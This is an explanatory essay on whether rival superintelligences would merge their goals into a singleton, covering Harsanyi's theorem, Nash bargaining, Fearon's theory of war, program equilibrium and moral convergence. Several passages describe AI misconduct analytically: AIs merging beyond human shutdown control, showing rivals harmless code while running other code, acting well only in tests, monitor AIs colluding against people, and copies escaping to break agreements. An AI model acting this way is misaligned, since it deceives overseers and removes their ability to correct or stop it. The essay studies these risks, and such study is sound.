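Perfectly loyal AI copies would explain why organisations became huge, but not why only one remained. Copies could trust each other because they served the same owner. Two giant organisations with different owners would lack that reason for trust, so they would still have to bargain, keep secrets and check for cheating. In Taagepera's projection, the world has an even chance of consisting of two equal states by about 3400, but reaching a single state takes another 400 years.

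One giant organisation might buy another, but the other's owner might refuse to sell or a government might forbid it. Conquest could be disastrous for both sides if they were nearly equal in strength. A voluntary merger would avoid a war and could make both sides richer, but they would first have to agree on the combined organisation's purpose.

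## How could rival superintelligences combine their goals?

When two companies merge, their owners can usually agree that the new company should make money. Two superintelligences might not share any such goal. In the most common example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, the other wants to turn it into staples, and neither cares about anything else.

In *trade or merge?*, a post to an internet mailing list, Dai (2008) proposed that rival superintelligences could combine their goals. He compared them with companies, which can either trade, and bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, and have more staff to supervise.

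AIs could avoid most of that supervision by building a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of theirs, and handing over all their information and property to it. They would have to check its goal only once, while building it, because afterwards it would pursue the compromise for its own sake. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Some minds may be unable to merge like this but able to rewrite their own goals. Dai thought a group of them could all adopt one combined goal if a trusted third party checked that each had done so. However, this process might stop at two groups, just short of a singleton, because no third party would be left to check them.

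LessWrong's *Values handshakes* gives the idea its usual name and quotes a version by the blogger Scott Alexander. A paperclip AI from Earth meets a thumbtack AI from the Andromeda galaxy, and both know the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could both rewrite themselves as a new AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Neither would risk destruction, waste resources on weapons or end up too weak to resist a third party.

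They could also avoid a war by dividing the universe, but a merged AI might use it better. Suppose there are two regions, each with 50 units of resources. A unit makes three paperclips or one staple in the first region, and one paperclip or three staples in the second. If a paperclip AI and a staple AI each took half of each region, they would make 100 paperclips and 100 staples. A merged AI could make 150 of each by using the first region only for paperclips and the second only for staples. Separate AIs could do equally well by swapping territory, but they would have to find every such swap and agree on its terms.

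### Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted average may seem an arbitrary way to combine two goals. But the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group has no other option. His theorem is about utility functions, which give each outcome a number so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The conditions are:

- each member chooses between gambles by their expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities;
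- the group chooses between gambles in the same way;
- the members and the group agree on the probabilities;
- if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

For two members, the group's utility function must then be

U = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the members' utility functions and w is the first member's weight. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, Harsanyi's 1955 paper used the indifference version of the last condition. On its own, this would allow a negative weight, so that the group worked against one of its members. To rule that out, the group must also prefer any gamble that all its members prefer.

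The proof is easiest to see on a graph where each gamble is a point, with its expected utility for the first member on one axis and for the second on the other. The last condition means that the group's utility depends only on where the point is. A coin toss between two gambles lies halfway between their points, and the group's utility for it must also be halfway between its utilities for the two gambles. If this holds for every pair of gambles, the group's utility must rise or fall at a constant rate in each direction, which makes it a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

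The result still holds approximately if the group is slightly unfaithful to its members. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a group violates the last condition only slightly, its utility function stays close to a weighted sum.

Harsanyi thought he had found a new basis for utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem was hardly relevant to ethics (discussed in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). Harsanyi's numbers describe how people choose between gambles, and may not measure how well their lives go.

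AIs that only want a workable deal can ignore this dispute, but they still have to agree on a scale for their utilities. If the paperclip AI multiplied all its utilities by ten, it would make the same choices as before, but its utilities would count for ten times as much in the sum. A weight of 0.6 therefore means nothing without a shared scale. The two AIs might, for example, each give 0 to their worst outcome and 100 to their best.

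### What a weight of 0.6 would do

Suppose the two AIs have 100 units of resources, all equally good for making paperclips or staples, and the paperclip AI has a weight of 0.6. If x units go to paperclips, 100 − x go to staples.

If both AIs have logarithmic utilities, each doubling of an AI's share is worth the same to it, so the first few units matter most. The merged AI maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(100 − x). At the best split, a small shift in either direction gains nothing, so 0.6/x = 0.4/(100 − x), which gives x = 60 and a 60 to 40 split of the resources.

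If both AIs have linear utilities, each extra unit is worth as much as the last. The merged AI maximises 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), which equals 40 + 0.2x, so it spends all 100 units on paperclips. A weight of 0.51 on paperclips would have the same effect, and a weight of 0.49 would send everything to staples.

A staple AI with linear utility would never agree to this. It could insist on building a 60–40 division into the successor. It could also accept a lottery with a 40% chance that the successor makes only staples, since it values that as much as 40 units for certain. AIs with logarithmic utilities would do almost anything to avoid such a lottery, because getting nothing would be infinitely bad for them.

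The all-or-nothing result depends on every unit being equally good for both goals. In the example with two regions, a merged AI with linear utilities would make 150 of each item at any weight between 0.25 and 0.75. But if somebody found a way after the merger to make two staples instead of one from each of the 100 units, a unit would be worth 0.8 as staples and still 0.6 as paperclips. The merged AI would then switch entirely to staples, although the weights had not changed.

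The superintelligences could instead multiply their utilities rather than add them. *Total utilitarianism is fine* explains that such a rule can select any division, even when utilities are linear. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would choose 60 units of paperclips and 40 of staples. But an AI that applied this rule to expected utilities would break Harsanyi's second condition, because it would prefer a coin toss between "all paperclips" and "all staples" to either one for certain. An agent that maximises expected utility never has that preference.

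Two AIs might nevertheless want a successor that is not rational by the usual standard. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that favours paperclips and another that favours staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail if, for instance, they fought a ruinous war. Suppose a merged AI would have a 99% chance of success if it pursued paperclips, or 98% if it pursued staples. If it gave the two goals equal weight, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Choosing the goal by coin toss would give each AI nearly a 50% chance, and both might accept that. Dai concluded that a successor that is not rational by the usual standard might be the only kind that two rational AIs could agree on.

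They could avoid this problem by tossing the coin first and then building an ordinary successor to pursue the winner's goal. The successor would be perfectly rational, but the loser would have good reason to back out after the toss.

### Who sets the weights?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't say what w should be. Even w = 1, which ignores the second agent completely, meets its basic conditions.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that each side's power will determine the terms of a compromise. It describes a race to build the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate them because they contain so much suffering. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. Both should prefer any compromise that each values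 at more than 50, such as keeping the ecosystems but removing most of the suffering, if they know how to do that. If one side were stronger, it could demand more. The essay cites the political scientist James Fearon, who observed that two fully informed states should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects each side's chance of winning to war.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a more exact rule in 1950. Each side works out how much utility it would get without a deal, and they choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over those amounts. Multiplying either side's utilities by ten would not change the outcome they choose, so they don't need to agree on a common scale.

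Suppose the paperclip and staple AIs have linear utilities and the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of the 100 units. On average, the paperclip AI would get 48 units from fighting and the staple AI would get 32. Dividing all 100 units in proportion to strength would give them 60 and 40. The Nash solution would give them 58 and 42, because each AI gets what it would expect from fighting plus half of the 20 units they save by avoiding war.

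| | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 48 | 32 |
| Division by strength | 60 | 40 |
| Nash solution | 58 | 42 |
| Nash solution if the staple AI has a new weapon | 46 | 54 |

In the last row, the staple AI has built a weapon that would halve whatever the paperclip AI got from a war. The staple AI gains 12 units without using the weapon. The rule gives both AIs a reason to arm before they negotiate, or to pretend that they have. If each could work out what the other was able to build, they could base the deal on predicted weapons and save the resources needed to build real ones.

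Both rules determine a division, which the AIs then have to turn into a goal for their successor. With logarithmic utilities, some value of w will make the successor choose the agreed division by itself. With linear utilities, the AIs would have to build the division into the successor's goal or hold a lottery.

When many AIs merge in stages, the order may matter too. Suppose three AIs have 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's power. If the two smaller ones merge in proportion to their strength and then merge with the largest in the same way, all three keep their original shares. If each merger instead splits its gains equally between the two sides, an AI's final share can depend on when it joined and with whom.

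### When the AIs disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two agents with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. He looked for Pareto optimal plans, meaning that no change could make one agent better off without making the other worse off, by their own estimates. He proved that under such a plan, the machine must judge each agent's interests by that agent's own beliefs. It must also adjust the weight it gives each agent's interests over time, in proportion to how well that agent predicted what the machine has observed.

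Suppose two agents start with weights of 0.5 each, and the first gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.4. If it rains, the machine multiplies each agent's weight by the probability that agent gave to rain. The results are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to sum to 1. If it stays dry, the machine uses the probabilities they gave to dry weather, 0.2 and 0.6. The results are then 0.1 and 0.3, so the new weights are 1/4 and 3/4.

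Both agents can agree to this because each expects to gain. The first agent expects its weight to average 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 0.58, and the second expects the same average for its own weight.

Critch gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights could not do this, because it would always halve the cake if Alice's weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise always give the whole cake to the same person.

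*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes the shifting weights as a way of settling bets. If the agents hold the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

In the long run, these bets could turn the compromise into rule by one agent. If the two agents never changed their forecasts and it rained on 70 days out of 100, the first agent's weight would end up about 5.7 million times as large as the second's. The better forecaster would win, whether or not it had better goals, and even a large initial advantage in power would not protect a bad forecaster for long.

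The shift would be much smaller if both agents learned from experience, because their forecasts would become similar and the weights would almost stop changing. Superintelligences that shared all their evidence before merging might disagree about very little. Critch suggests that an agent might give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid shifting weights by weakening the Pareto condition. They argue that a society need not endorse a unanimous choice if its members support it because of contradictory beliefs. A society can then average both its members' beliefs and their utilities.

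That may be reasonable for a society, but AIs can refuse to merge if they expect to be worse off. Dai described two AIs that find a locked safe. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. The contents are worth 3 units to each AI, and trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2. Separately, each AI would try its own combination, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, for an expected value of only 1.35, and would leave the safe shut. Since both AIs can foresee this, neither would agree to merge.

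Dai has also suggested that Critch's result might not apply to every kind of agent. He expects AIs to choose a decision procedure that is "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents using it can merge into a third that also uses it. His candidate is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best plan for all possible observations in advance and never revises it. He admitted he had not thought about this for long.

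A bad forecaster might still lose influence over an updateless agent, even though such an agent would have no weights to revise. In Critch's proof, the weights shift because the machine follows the best overall plan for its starting weights. An updateless agent that chose the same plan in advance would also favour the first agent if it rained. To prevent this, the two agents would have to merge under a plan that both could already see how to improve.

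### What if an AI has no utility function?

AIs can combine their utility functions only if they have them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that even an AI that behaves as though it has a utility function may store it in a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. This objection is strong for systems like today's, because developers train language models without giving them an explicit utility function. An AI might also have preferences that don't fit expected utility, and then Harsanyi's theorem would not apply to it.

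Dai replied that AIs might not need to write their goals down. If two AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, a successor could maximise a weighted average of the two outputs. The AIs would probably still have to examine those parts to set fair weights. Dai also argued that AIs that could separate their goals from the rest of their minds would outcompete those that couldn't, because they could merge.

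He thought that even AIs without utility functions could negotiate and build a joint successor whose values were a compromise. People do something similar when they raise children, but parents tend to keep their property for as long as possible, whereas the AIs would hand theirs over immediately.

This reply allows many more kinds of mind to merge, but it loses the precision of the formula. The two AIs would have to judge their successor by its behaviour, and each might worry that the successor would favour the other in situations they had not tested. Dai expects AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, to merge more easily. He considers this bad news for humanity, presumably because human values are much harder to specify.

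### Could an AI merge if people can shut it down?

Many safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, which means that people can correct them or shut them down. Dai pointed out in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that corrigibility might prevent AI systems from merging.

Suppose a corrigible AI wants to merge with an AI that nobody can shut down. If people could shut down the merged AI, they could stop it from pursuing the second AI's goals, so the second AI would probably refuse. If they couldn't, the corrigible AI would have helped create an AI beyond human control. Two corrigible AIs could face the same problem if they answered to different people. If merging brought a large advantage, developers might feel pressure to give up control so that their AIs could compete.

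The people in charge could negotiate the merger themselves. Critch had a similar case in mind, in which two countries build one AI system together instead of racing to build two. The countries could agree to control the system jointly and keep the power to shut it down. This would not help with an AI that had already escaped its owners, but a corrigible AI could still trade with it. The harder deals were to make and enforce, the more the corrigible AI would lose by trading instead of merging. In the example with two regions, swapping land would achieve as much as a merger.

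Robin Hanson compared people in a world of far more capable machines to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. They would have few useful skills, but he hoped they could live well if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replied that merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace, so trying to preserve today's laws for that purpose would probably be futile.

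This worry has some historical support. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. However, a merged AI would respect people's property if enough of the goals that went into it favoured doing so. People whose AIs were powerful when the merger happened could therefore secure some protection, while everyone else would depend on those people's goodwill.

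### Are two AIs with one compromise already one agent?

Two AIs might agree to act on the same compromise without ever building a successor. One participant in the forum discussions claimed that any two AIs that can communicate are already indistinguishable from a single AI with a different utility function. Dai claimed more narrowly that separate machines running the same decision procedure can count as one machine spread over several places.

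Communication alone is clearly not enough to combine two AIs' goals, since enemies communicate when they negotiate a ceasefire. A fixed compromise comes closer, but it may not cover everything. Suppose two AIs have agreed to split all known resources 60 to 40, and one of them discovers a new source of energy. If each tries to claim it, they are still two agents with a contract, whereas AIs with combined goals would already want to use it in the same way and would have nothing to negotiate. Similarly, a paperclip AI that found a safe way to cheat would be tempted only if it still cared more about paperclips than about the compromise.

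On List and Pettit's account of group agency, such a pair could be one agent on two computers if it had a way to keep its beliefs and goals consistent. To be a singleton, it would also have to be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy, including one from either half of itself.

Agents can share a goal without being in contact. Caspar Oesterheld considers civilisations that are too far apart to influence each other, and argues that they would gain most from cooperation if they all maximised the same weighted sum of their utility functions. They would then pursue a single goal across the universe, but none could help another put down a rebellion, so they would be separate singletons at most.

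## What could stop them from reaching or keeping an agreement?

Two AIs may go to war even if both know that a merger would leave them better off. States have been in this position for centuries. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from reaching a settlement that reflects their chances of winning, when both sides should prefer that to fighting.

In his main example, two states dispute $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If one state is stronger, the range of acceptable deals moves in its favour but does not disappear. Suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A a fraction c₁ of the prize and state B a fraction c₂. Unless they enjoy gambling, both will prefer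 any deal that gives A a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

### Why rational states fight

Fearon's first explanation is that states have secrets and reasons to bluff. If each state in the example were sure of victory, each would expect $80 from a war, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. They could compare evidence, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither could trust what the other said.

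A state may also have to hide its strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and backing it up by explaining the plan of attack could have ruined the plan. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

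States that agree about the odds may still face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise because there is no sheriff to enforce it.

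A large advantage to attacking first makes this worse. If the first to attack won the $100 three times out of four, a surprise attack would be worth $75 − $20 = $55 on average. Each state would then need at least $55 to keep the peace, or $110 in total, but they have only $100 to divide. Fearon doubts that states have often faced an advantage this large, but AIs that could disable each other with a sudden cyberattack might.

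Finally, the two sides may want something they cannot divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon found indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) went further, arguing that both sides should prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, since war destroys part of the prize and the lottery doesn't. The obstacle is that they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

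### Rolling a die instead of fighting

Wei Dai gave an example of this difficulty in a 2019 forum discussion about AIs. Country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war, both countries know this, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with B keeping its independence only on a ten. This would give both countries the same odds as a war without the cost.

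But if nobody can enforce the result, A can attack anyway when it loses the roll. It will do so if conquering B is worth more than about $1.1 trillion to it. B's chance of staying independent would then fall from 10% to 1%, because it would have to win both the roll and the war. Rolling would still save B $0.9 trillion on average, since war would happen only one time in ten, but B should refuse to roll if it values its independence at more than $10 trillion. B could instead surrender immediately in return for compensation for its lost 10% chance, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control.

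Promises are especially hard to believe when the balance of power is about to change. In one of Powell's models, a declining state that cares about the long term will attack a rising one if the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The rising state could promise to share its future gains, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. A slower change is less dangerous because the rising state can make concessions along the way.

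Rapid progress in AI could cause jumps of this size. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state succeeds, and that this risk comes more from commitment problems than from secrets.

### Programs that read each other

Machines might be able to make promises that people cannot, because a machine could show others the code that determines what it will do. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table gives A's score, then B's.

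| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So two rational players who meet once will both defect and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose A submits the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". If B submits the same text, both programs cooperate and both players score 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B scores at most 1. So when both submit this program, neither can gain by changing its program on its own. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

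He proved that similar programs can sustain almost any outcome of almost any game, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to punish it. The players need no court or police, because the programs carry out the punishment themselves.

These programs are fragile, because a single extra space in one's code would make two of them defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that avoid this problem by trying to prove things about each other. The simplest one cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

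It is not obvious what two copies of this program would do, since each one's choice depends on the other's. Let P be the statement that they cooperate. If a proof of P existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The copies' proof system can prove this from the program's code. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that whenever a system like this can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and if the copies can search through long enough proofs, they will find it and cooperate.

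*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can exploit such a program. The system proves only true statements, so the program never cooperates with an opponent that is going to defect. However, two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

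A program could also simulate its opponent instead of looking for a proof. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. If they occasionally cooperate without running a simulation, the chain eventually ends. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

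### Language models with visible programs

It is much easier to prove things about a short program than about a large neural network. But a language model can write a short program to play a game on its behalf, and other models can try to read it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could predict if each of 239 programs for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

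The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Between stages, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which a player can gain by taking the other's coins.

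The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than those opponents. This is mildly encouraging for agreements between AIs, though visible code may not be what protected the opponents, because they could also see how earlier rounds had gone. More capable models would probably be better at reading code, but they might also be better at hiding their intentions in it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other.

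*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate interpreters, which predict what a rival's program will do without proving it. This would work for many more programs than proof does, but without a guarantee that the prediction is right. A model that is wrong about one program in eight may be good enough for a game with coins, but not for deciding whether to disarm.

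### Building the successor together

Two AIs that could not read each other's code might still be able to trust a successor they had built together. They could agree on its design, build it somewhere both could watch, and transfer their resources to it a little at a time, so that neither would gain much by stopping early. If they started with equal resources, the successor would be as strong as either of them once each had handed over a third, and as strong as both together once each had handed over half. From then on, it could enforce the rest of the deal itself.

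A jointly built machine might also let rivals learn who would probably win a war without revealing their secrets to each other. In 1904, a neutral inspector could have studied Russia's and Japan's war plans and announced only each side's odds of winning. Russia would have learned that it was overconfident without learning how Japan meant to attack. Rival AIs could build such an inspector and promise in advance to accept its estimate. But a weak side might refuse the inspection or prolong the negotiations while it grew stronger.

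### Is the code on display the code that runs?

An AI could show its rivals a harmless program and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this could cancel the entire benefit of visible code. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, then the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, leaving aside programs chosen at random. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore go back to defecting. Testing a rival's program has the same weakness, because an AI that can tell a test from a real situation can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

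Even partial information about each other can help systems cooperate. In the same paper's experiments, which used fixed programs and not language models, programs cooperated more when they could see more about each other. The researchers regard this as a possible danger, because when people use one AI system to check another, the two systems might cooperate against them. People may therefore want to limit what such systems can learn about each other.

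Joint construction avoids some of this difficulty, because both AIs can watch the successor's code being installed. But each would have to be sure that the other had handed over everything. If one secretly kept 10 of its 50 units, the successor would have 90 and could probably defeat it in open conflict, but the 10 units might be enough to win if they included a weapon that worked best as a surprise.

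In the discussion with Dai, Richard Ngo also suggested that an AI that could copy itself anywhere in the world might break an agreement and disappear. People have bodies, so it is hard for them to hide from a government that wants to punish them. He added that AIs might have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

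A copy in hiding would still need computers and electricity, and it would have to give up any factories or land it could not take with it. For an AI that wants paperclips, losing its factories may be a worse punishment than losing a few copies of itself. Ngo's objection is strongest for agreements not to do something that needs few resources, such as releasing a dangerous virus. It is weaker for an agreement to share a continent's mines, because an AI would have to come back and use the mines to break it.

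### Are shared values enough?

Robin Hanson found it implausible that AIs would coordinate vastly better than people. He had pointed out that even agents with identical values may coordinate badly. Dai asked what else would hinder such agents, since most of the coordination problems he saw in the real world came from conflicting values.

One obstacle is a lack of information. Two ambulance crews with the same goal may both drive to one accident and leave another unattended. A radio would prevent this, so AIs that can communicate quickly should rarely have the problem, although AIs in different star systems might have it often.

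Dai also argued more generally that designers of AI can try far more kinds of mind than biological evolution has, and that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans are. Since coordination is a competitive advantage, designers will look for such minds. He accepted that designers might have to give up some of this ability to get something else they wanted, but saw no particular reason to expect it.

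Another participant replied that cooperation is not always an advantage, because an agent can do even better by benefiting from others' cooperation without giving anything in return. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. That is fair, but his argument then depends on AIs being able to check on each other. It is also about which minds will eventually succeed, so the first superintelligences might still coordinate poorly and fight a war before better designs replaced them.

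### Races to commit first

The ability to make binding promises can cause conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a similar danger for AIs, which he called the commitment races problem. An AI may gain by committing before its rivals do, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the consequences or learned much about the others.

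Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units, and each has irrevocably committed to rejecting any share below 60. They cannot make a deal, even if each can read the other's code perfectly. Program equilibrium does not solve this problem, because Tennenholtz's theorem allows stable programs for almost any split and gives no reason to choose one over another.

An AI can discourage greedy demands by sometimes refusing them. If it thinks 50 is fair and its rival demands 60, it could accept with a probability slightly below 50/60, or about 83%. The rival would then expect slightly less than 50 from its demand and would do better to ask for 50. The AI would not have to refuse every unequal offer, so a small disagreement would not always end in disaster. But if the rival sincerely believed 55 was its fair share and would not give way, about one negotiation in eleven would still fail.

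### What greater intelligence would change

Superintelligences would probably disagree less than people do about who would win a war, because they could reason more accurately from the same evidence and perhaps build an inspector to examine what they wanted to keep secret. But they may also be better at lying, and it is hard to know whether lying or detecting lies would improve faster. Better information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims in the months before September 1939 and went to war because it was unwilling to satisfy them.

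AIs that can enforce a lottery should have little trouble with a prize that can't be divided, because they can draw lots for it. Their ability to enforce the result depends more on whether others can inspect them than on how intelligent they are, and more intelligent AIs may be harder to inspect. Intelligence probably helps least with choosing among the many deals that both sides would accept, because each AI can use its extra intelligence to push for a larger share through arguments, threats or commitments.

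If AIs learned to make enforceable agreements, they would have less reason to merge. Suppose two AIs each earn 50 units a year and spend 10 of them guarding against the other. A merger would save 20 units a year. A treaty that let them disarm safely might cut each one's spending to 1, and a merger would then save only 2. They might prefer to keep their separate goals, especially if they disagreed about the terms of a merger. If neither could overrule the other, the result would be a multipolar world that could last as long as the treaty.

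Unlike merged AIs, the members of such a world would have to keep checking that everyone was complying. Powell shows that this continuing expense can lead to war, because a state may decide that removing a threat once would cost less than deterring it forever. A plural order based on treaties would therefore be most stable if verification continued to require few resources and no member or newcomer could suddenly become much stronger than the rest.

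## Would all advanced minds come to share the same values?

A singleton could form without anyone winning a race or negotiating if advanced minds independently came to share the same values, much as sharks and dolphins independently evolved similar bodies. Bostrom calls this "convergent evolution". He counts the result as a singleton because a population that agreed about everything important could solve global coordination problems without a government. Its members would hardly need treaties, because none of them would gain by cheating. They would have no arms races, because none of them would fear weapons in the hands of someone with the same aims.

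Two minds can have the same goal and still be enemies. In 1788 Immanuel Kant mocked this kind of harmony by quoting a pledge attributed to King Francis I of France: "What my brother Charles wants, I want too." Charles was Emperor Charles V, and both men wanted Milan. Two AIs that each want "more for me" will likewise fight over every unit of resources, whereas two that want as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, can disagree only about how to make them.

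People can also agree on rules while wanting different things, as neighbours do when they respect each other's fences. Such rules prevent many conflicts, but they would make the world a singleton only if they amounted to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code. So anyone who argues that advanced minds will agree must also show that they will agree on goals they can share, or on rules strong enough to keep rivals united.

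### Would intelligent minds discover the same moral facts?

One argument starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It has three premises:

- there are moral facts;
- a sufficiently intelligent mind will find them;
- a mind that finds them will want to act on them.

If all three are true, civilisations that never met could agree about cruelty for the same reason that they would agree about prime numbers.

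The third premise is the hardest to defend. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. A planner needs a model of the world and a way to rank outcomes, and a designer could change the ranking without making the model worse. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might know every moral fact, and use this knowledge to predict what people will do, without caring about any of it. A moral realist can reply that a mind unmoved by suffering has not fully understood why suffering is bad. But this builds caring into the meaning of "understanding", and a machine without that kind of understanding could still design effective weapons.

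The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who until recently directed a British government programme on safe AI, has turned to moral realism as a basis for coalitions of aligned AIs, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. In *Dialogue*, a written debate, Davidad explains that he once took the game-playing system AlphaZero as strong evidence that an AI can have strategic skill without moral skill. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to make an AI good at strategy is to have it learn almost every human concept, including goodness, and make those concepts more coherent. He thinks language models grasped the concept of goodness somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

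Davidad's opponent in the debate replied that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that anyone who had really discovered what goodness is should be able to say which constitutions are strictly better than others. Davidad accepts that models often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. He also says that talking to language models helped restore his confidence in moral realism. His opponent suspects that people draw out answers that match their own psychology, which would make such conversations poor evidence.

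Even if Davidad is right about today's models, their agreement would be weak evidence about all possible minds. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so they could share its values whether or not those values are true. Agreement between systems that had learned about the world without human text would be much stronger evidence. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but it learned only about board games, so its lack of morality is not conclusive either.

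The Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) asks whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". They point out that if it were likely, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future. In a summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that we are very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default. The essay considers it more plausible that some people will converge and then compromise with the rest.

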